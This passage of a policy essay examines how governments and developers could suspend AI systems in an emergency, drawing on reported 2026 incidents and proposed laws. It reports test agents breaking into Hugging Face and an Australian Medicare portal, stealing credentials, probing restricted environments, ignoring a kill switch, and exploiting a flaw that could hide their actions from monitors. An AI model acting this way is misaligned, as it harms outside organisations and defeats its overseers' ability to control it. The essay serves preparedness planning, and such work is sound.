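### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements, which are almost identical.

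Neither announcement defines "incident". Shortly before the two presidents met again on 18 and 19 November, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The most obvious use of the channel would be to explain that an intrusion by an AI agent was an accident. If American agents entered a Chinese power network, for instance, officials in Beijing would have good reason to suspect a deliberate attack.

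After the November meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement was not in any written statement. It also doesn't cover what officials should do when an AI system gets out of control.

### What developers have promised

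At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Such policies help a company decide whether to build or release a model. An emergency raises other questions, such as who can interrupt an expensive training run at night and who will call an organisation whose systems an AI agent has entered.

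Industry groups have prepared some response material. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes a library of sample "playbooks", though each is closer to a template. They include procedures for detecting corrupted training data and attempts to trick a model with hidden instructions. Both procedures deal with attacks on an AI system, so they would have been less useful in July, when agents themselves became the attackers.

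### The attack on Hugging Face

On 11 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not told them to attack it. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also entered OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

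Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI itself had been affected. Three days later, OpenAI was investigating a break-in on its own systems and began cancelling the stolen credentials. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some too, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident.

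OpenAI announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026). The victim had contained the attack in about two days, while OpenAI, which was running the agents, took nine days to discover its own role. Agents were still finding weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment on 19 July.

OpenAI already had technology that could have shortened the delay. It concludes in its technical report that the safeguards it uses for released products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it seems not to have applied them fully to this research. It also promised to centralise its incident response, which suggests that responsibility had been too scattered. As in the money fund run of March 2020, having a tool ready was of little use until someone recognised the problem.

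The published reviews are good evidence about the attack but weaker on OpenAI's response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis ends a week before OpenAI realised what had happened.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

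An earlier incident went unreported for much longer. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal run by Services Australia, which administers Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

At least 44 days passed before OpenAI discovered the access. It then took between 10 and 40 days to notify the government, depending on when in August it made the discovery. A 15-day limit like California's would have required faster notice only if OpenAI found the access before 26 August, and would not have shortened the time before discovery. OpenAI may have needed time to verify what its agents had done, but a government can't protect its systems or warn people about an intrusion until it knows about it.

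Other developers were also slow to detect or confirm incidents. The TechRadar article reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that nobody noticed for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. The article counts roughly 30 incidents that four large developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. Its author sells security services, and his choice of cases may favour his argument, but the long delays at several companies make it unlikely that OpenAI's experience was unusual.

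### Did the second pause come faster?

OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.

The start date of the first pause is less clear. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, and its later account, *Path to Astra*, dates the restart of its largest planned run to 28 August. OpenAI said training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

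| Step | July attack | September incident |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident begins** | 11 July | 20 September |
| **OpenAI learns of its agents' role** | 20 July | Apparently 20 September |
| **Containment** | Attack over by about 13 July, OpenAI cancels credentials from 19 July | Apparently 20 September |
| **Public notice from OpenAI** | 21 July | By 25 September |
| **Wider pause begins** | Between 20 July and 18 August | Between 20 and 25 September |
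| **Training resumes** | 28 August for the largest run | 1 October |

The second pause began within five days of the start of its incident, while the first took at least nine. The two could have been equally quick if measured from the day OpenAI understood what had happened, since the first pause came between 0 and 29 days after that and the second between 0 and 5. The September pause was also broader, which makes its speed more impressive.

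But the result depends on what caused the second pause. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* also describes it as a response to growing reports of agents going beyond their tasks. If OpenAI was responding to those earlier events, it took weeks or months to pause.

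Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, two cases prove very little. The September incident was smaller and happened inside a training run OpenAI controlled, so it was probably easier to notice. OpenAI was also under far more public pressure by then. Staff may have learned from July, but managers may simply have been more willing to accept the drawbacks of stopping. Neither pause shows whether OpenAI could shut down a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers.

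OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. They found unknown software flaws and new routes to the internet, which the company says it fixed before restarting. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes moving training into an offline environment. These are substantial changes for an 11-day pause. But the day before that report came out, METR and Redwood reported other weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither group had verified the fixes.

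### Proposals for emergency plans

Researchers called for better preparation well before these incidents. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examined how well the US government could detect, prevent and respond to the threat in three scenarios: a powerful AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals one, or users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The paper recommended using such scenarios to find gaps and write plans. The July attack was a limited version of the first scenario, and it supports the paper's emphasis on detection because a victim noticed the attack before the developer or any government did.

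*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, focuses on the first scenario. It divides the problem into detecting a loss of control, escalating it to people who can act, and containing it. It calls for a shared definition, agreed warning signs, and closer coordination between developers and governments. The October practices now supply a definition and many containment steps. Escalation remains weak because developers' reports about an agent's behaviour are often voluntary, and the officials who receive them may have no power to intervene.

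*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a November 2025 paper by James Zhang and colleagues, considers how Chinese authorities are extending their general emergency system to advanced AI. That system has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. The paper proposes that developers test models for dangerous capabilities before release and decide in advance which safeguards each result would require. This proposal fits prevention and warning well but helps less with response and recovery, where the July attack exposed the most confusion.

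Japan's AI Safety Institute warns about the opposite mistake of shutting down too much. If responders can't see what an AI system has done or limit its actions, they may have to suspend everything connected to it. The institute therefore wants organisations to judge their systems by how well people can observe and contain them. OpenAI's broad pause in September illustrates the problem, although it was probably the safer choice while flaws remained unidentified.

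Some groups have started to rehearse for AI emergencies. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute exercise in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system that is failing in a high-stakes setting. Such an exercise can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but not whether a shutdown control would work on a real system.

Within one week in November 2026, California and members of Congress put forward three proposals for stronger powers, all of which assume that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe and act on it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the proposals don't specify what evidence would justify an emergency shutdown or whether anyone has tested the procedure. A separate Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents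 within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

None of the three shutdown proposals was law by late November. After the midterm elections, Wiblin wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that there were signs mandatory incident reports and "kill switches" could win large majorities in both parties. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

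## What would an AI equivalent need, and where does the comparison fail?

An AI equivalent of the Federal Reserve's preparation would need a pre-drafted order or agreement, settled legal authority, contacts who can stop a system at any hour, and a team that has handled real incidents. In the United States, legal authority is the weakest of these. In June 2026 the government forced a developer to withdraw two models within hours, but it relied on export law, which is poorly suited to AI emergencies. The comparison with the Fed is limited because the 2008 facilities had already worked in a crisis and offered loans that firms could refuse, whereas officials may have to compel an AI developer to act on uncertain evidence.

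### Matching the parts

The matches in this table are inferences from the purpose of each part of the Fed's preparation, though several of the AI items also appear in published proposals.

| Part of the Fed's preparation | Purpose | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| **2008 term sheets** | A finished text that staff could revise | A pre-drafted suspension order, or an agreement that developers sign in advance |
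| **Legal opinions and draft resolutions** | Who could approve a loan, and on what grounds | A cleared memorandum on who may order what |
| **Primary dealers and clearing banks** | Firms and payment systems already in daily use | Named contacts at developers and cloud providers, with tested shutdown controls |
| **Staff and contractors from 2008** | Practical knowledge of how the facilities ran | A standing team that has handled real incidents |
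| **The Treasury's loss protection** | Who would pay if loans failed | A rule on who pays for a mistaken suspension |

A cleared memorandum is one that lawyers at all the agencies involved have agreed on in advance. It would answer questions that are hard to settle during an emergency, such as whether an official may order a developer to stop an internal training run or a cloud company to cut off a customer. The New York Fed's legal memos did this for emergency loans, and they were still available in 2008, although the matching contract was not.

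Cloud companies belong on the contact list because developers run many of their models on rented computers. If a developer's own controls fail, the cloud company may still be able to disconnect the machines. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a "kill switch" and got past several other safeguards, so staff had to stop it by hand.

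*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, and a permanent government unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. The Fed's experience suggests giving such a unit regular work. In both crises, the facilities that opened fastest used arrangements that staff already relied on every day. A team that deals with small incidents every month is more likely to know whom to call at each company than a committee that waits for a catastrophe.

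### The order of 12 June 2026

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter on 12 June ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. He says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

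The two sides disagree about how dangerous the models were. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. A cloud company on an emergency contact list may therefore have commercial interests in the outcome, much like the asset managers the Fed hired.

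On 2 June the White House set up a voluntary framework for federal oversight of advanced models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes the order that followed as improvisation.

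The restriction lasted 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter of 30 June in which the Commerce Department said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models. Anthropic restored access the next day. It had agreed to steps that would make Fable's cyber capabilities harder to abuse, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), a condition too vague to test a model against.

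Anthropic obeyed the order faster than the Fed opened any of its facilities, though switching off a service is simpler than lending money. A prepared document would have improved the order's content more than its speed. With one, officials could have given written reasons, limited the order to the disputed capability, exempted the foreign researchers who might be needed to fix the problem, and stated what would end the suspension. But the June case was about people misusing a model, so it only partly tests how officials would handle an AI agent acting without instructions.

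### Which existing powers could support an order?

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) ranks the laws the US government could use to oversee advanced AI without new legislation. It lists the Defense Production Act, the export regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the most promising. It considers how to track and license models, which is a different task from stopping one in an emergency, and concludes that a robust system would almost certainly need a new law.

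The export regulations allow the fastest action. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The department did not publish its legal basis for the June order, but Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on this power. He considers three things the department might have claimed to control:

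- **The model's weights**, the billions of numbers that make up the model. They fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the developer's servers when customers use the model online, so controlling them would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users.
- **Dangerous outputs**, such as instructions for a cyberattack. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes some of what a model writes.
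- **Any foreign use of the model.** Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software online. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not go that far.

Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the government's argument that export controls have always applied to software and intangible technology, and that they exist to govern products with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced AI models. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, objects that the government used a tool designed for foreign adversaries against a model it had reviewed before launch.

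Even on the government's reading, export law would be a poor basis for stopping an AI agent. It limits who may receive or use a technology, not what the technology may do. If American staff train a model on American computers, the Commerce Department may have no export to block until an agent reaches a foreign system. The department would have had trouble using export law to stop the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July.

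The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President broad authority to direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop limits on how its models could be used, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). Forcing a company to drop such limits is almost the opposite of shutting its models down. An analysis in Lawfare that month argued that the Act's reach depends on what the government demands, and that powers designed for steel mills and tank factories are awkward to apply to AI safeguards.

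The Biden administration had used the Act to order developers to report on their training and safety tests. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that the President had no authority for some of that order's provisions. The wording it analyses is about making critical technology available when the country needs it. A demand for a developer's logs might fit that purpose, but an order to switch a model off would be harder to justify. As of February, the Act had been extended only to September 2026, so a lawyer would first have to check that it was still in force.

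The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict dealings with foreign parties after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The law would suit an emergency in which a foreign group had stolen a model, but not an accident inside an American company.

### Would the proposed laws fill the gap?

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. It covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to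 Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Broadband Breakfast also points out a gap in the bill, which applies only to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the new power might not have applied, even though the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role.

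The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The judge could act only on an imminent threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Requiring a judge's approval would give the developer some protection against a political or careless decision. But the threshold is so high that an AI agent could break into many companies without coming close to it, and the draft comes from a company that the bill would regulate.

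Until Congress chooses between such schemes, the developer's consent is probably the safest legal basis for stopping an internal model. A developer could sign an agreement now that commits it to a short suspension under stated conditions, just as banks sign the discount window's standard agreement before they need a loan.

### A filled-in template

The following example is an illustration. The incident, the companies and the time limits are invented, and no agency has adopted the template.

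Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. a hospital group finds an unknown program copying files from its servers. The traffic comes from a cloud company, whose records point to an AI developer that is testing an unreleased model. The developer's duty officer can see several hundred agents running but can't immediately tell which entered the hospital group's systems.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An agent has apparently entered an outside computer system without permission, and either the developer's logs or the cloud company's records support this. Nobody has to prove harm or intent. |
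| **Coverage** | The suspected model, including copies in training and internal testing, and any other agents that share its passwords or keys. Listed essential users move to an earlier version. |
| **Action** | Within one hour, the developer stops the agents, cuts their internet access, cancels their passwords and keys, and preserves the model and logs. If it does not confirm this in time, the cloud company disconnects the machines. |
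| **Decision-maker** | The developer's duty officer may act alone. Otherwise the Secretary of Commerce or a named deputy decides, and informs Homeland Security. |
| **Legal basis** | The emergency agreement that the developer and the cloud company signed in advance. If either refuses to comply, government lawyers use the cleared memorandum to choose a statutory power or go to court. |
| **Duration** | 72 hours, with one extension of seven days if the decision-maker gives written reasons. Any longer suspension needs the developer's consent or a court order. |
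| **Conditions for resuming** | The developer has found the cause, replaced the stolen credentials and searched for copies of the model elsewhere. A repeat of the incident in a closed test sets off the alarm, and an outside team has checked the results. |
| **Disclosure** | The hospital learns at once, and the public within 24 hours. Congress receives a report within seven days. Details of unfixed flaws stay confidential. |

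Suppose the hospital reaches the developer at 3:00 a.m. and the duty officer finds matching entries in the logs at 3:20. She issues the suspension without having to decide whether the model is dangerous in general or ask an executive to approve the cost. The developer has until 4:20 to confirm that it has stopped the agents. If it doesn't confirm, the cloud company disconnects the machines. Engineers and officials then have three days to find out what happened.

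The trigger is deliberately low, because a threshold based on deaths or large losses could leave agents running while people argued about the damage. A low trigger will cause some mistaken suspensions, so each suspension is short. Three mistaken suspensions of 72 hours would total nine days, half the length of the June restriction. The trigger is also easier to apply than "serious and immediate danger", the standard in the outline of the SAFE AI Act. Bureau of AI criticises that standard as a matter of judgement. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response.

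The entry on essential users reflects part of the AI Kill Switch Act, which lists switching to a backup system or an earlier version as possible measures and mentions the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The entry also needs to be consistent with a presidential memorandum of June 2026. Just Security quotes a provision that no company should be able to disable, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system that national security staff depend on. A developer that shut down such a system at 3:20 a.m. could face a conflict between its safety agreement and its military contract, unless the two had already been made consistent.

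Wasil and colleagues give similar first steps for a more extreme scenario, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. They say the government should halt further development, secure the model's weights and bring together AI and security experts within 48 hours. Securing the weights matters because officials cannot recall copies that others have taken. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, supports strict conditions on resuming because responders who relax containment before removing the threat return to where they started, and a hostile system may have left inactive copies on other computers.

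### Where the comparison fails

Officials in 2020 could see how the 2008 facilities had performed, but no AI measure has a comparable record. The June order and OpenAI's pauses stopped models on computers the developers controlled, and nobody knows how much harm this prevented.

People do plan for events without a precedent. Wasil and colleagues borrow their approach from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare without knowing what form a threat will take or when it will come. The New York Fed used scenario sheets to prepare for Y2K in the same way. Such plans can still miss the main problem, as Britain's influenza exercise missed the economic effects of a pandemic. They are most likely to help with tasks that many emergencies share, such as finding the right person, preserving evidence and disconnecting a machine.

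Small incidents and exercises can supply some of the missing experience. Developers could use the same template for minor and major intrusions, and record how long each step took. Bureau of AI recommends documenting who can disable each system, how long it takes and what else stops working, then running a live drill where possible. It calls a shutdown order that nobody can carry out "a paper control". Drills would have to be regular, since organisations lose skills they don't use. They also wouldn't show whether the controls work on a system that resists them.

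The Fed's facilities were voluntary, and most companies that could have used the CPFF never did. An official who compels a developer to act needs stronger evidence, because a loan to a firm that didn't need it is normally repaid with interest, while a mistaken suspension takes a service away from its users. Anthropic said the June order affected a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Compulsion can also discourage companies from reporting incidents. A dealer short of cash could get help by approaching the Fed, but a developer that expects a long shutdown has a reason to stay quiet. An updated version of the FRONTIER Act, another House bill on advanced AI, would require broader incident reporting and add civil penalties for near misses. If those penalties fall on companies that report promptly, they could give developers even more reason to hide incidents. In American aviation, by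 contrast, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional errors to NASA's confidential system can usually avoid a penalty.

An advance agreement with short, fixed suspensions would give developers less to fear from reporting, but a developer can refuse to sign. The failed request before the June order suggests that officials can't rely on cooperation when they and a developer disagree about the danger, so they would still need a law to back up the agreement.

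Authority is also more divided than it was for the Fed. Section 13(3) states who must approve an emergency loan. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the decision to Homeland Security, Anthropic's draft would give it to a judge at the request of Commerce, and California's proposals would add a state power. If a template left the decision-maker blank, officials would have to settle the most contested question during the emergency. Other governments have an interest too, since some allies were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when the June order cut off their access.

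AI models change much faster than commercial paper. A three-month company note worked the same way in 2020 as in 2008, yet the Fed still had to correct its new terms within days. The AI Kill Switch Act tries to deal with this by having Homeland Security update the bill's definitions every year, according to Tom's Hardware. A year may be too long when developers release new models every few months.

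A template can partly avoid this problem if it sets the procedure in advance and leaves the technical details to be filled in later. The main page would state who decides, for how long and with what right of appeal. A separate dated list would name the current models, monitoring tools and contacts, and someone would have to check it every month or two. The New York Fed's lawyers used version numbers and warnings about old memos for a similar purpose.

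Some technical changes would also make the procedure obsolete. The illustrated template assumes that a developer or cloud company controls the computers. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental losses of control, which circuit breakers can interrupt, from cases in which an AI system works against the people trying to contain it. Circuit breakers act automatically and are easy to reset. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent, which happened four times in March 2020. Against a hostile system, a one-page suspension would be only the first step. Containing it might require a planned series of stronger measures, such as cutting off networks or large amounts of computing power, and Gruetzemacher thinks those need authorisation at the level of national security.

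The Fed also had days to act, and it was trying to calm markets rather than stop an adversary that might study its plans for weaknesses. A fast-moving AI agent may have to be halted automatically at first, with an official only confirming or extending the halt.

### What should be public?

The Fed published its term sheets because borrowers and investors needed to know the terms. The readers of a suspension template would include attackers and possibly the AI systems themselves. A detailed description of the alarms and shutdown controls could help an AI agent avoid them. Passwords, emergency phone numbers, monitoring methods and unfixed flaws should stay private.

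There is much less reason to keep the rules secret. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, noted that the government had not published the June order and that outsiders could hardly judge who was right. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Other developers could not tell what would lead to a similar order against them, and critics suspected that the government was punishing a company it disliked. Publishing the trigger and legal basis would have made that suspicion easier to test.

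China has already published part of such a document. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a national guide from September 2025 that sorts generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, with responses for each stage of an emergency. The guide mainly covers harmful content and ordinary security problems, so it is not a model for stopping a runaway agent, but it shows that a government can publish its severity scale and response stages in advance.

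The American government could publish the blank template and the legal memorandum in the same way, including the points on which its lawyers disagree. Developers and courts could then challenge them before an emergency. After a suspension, officials could report to Congress on the schedule the Fed follows for its emergency loans. But they should usually name the developer much sooner than the Fed names its borrowers, because other organisations need to check whether the same agents have entered their systems.
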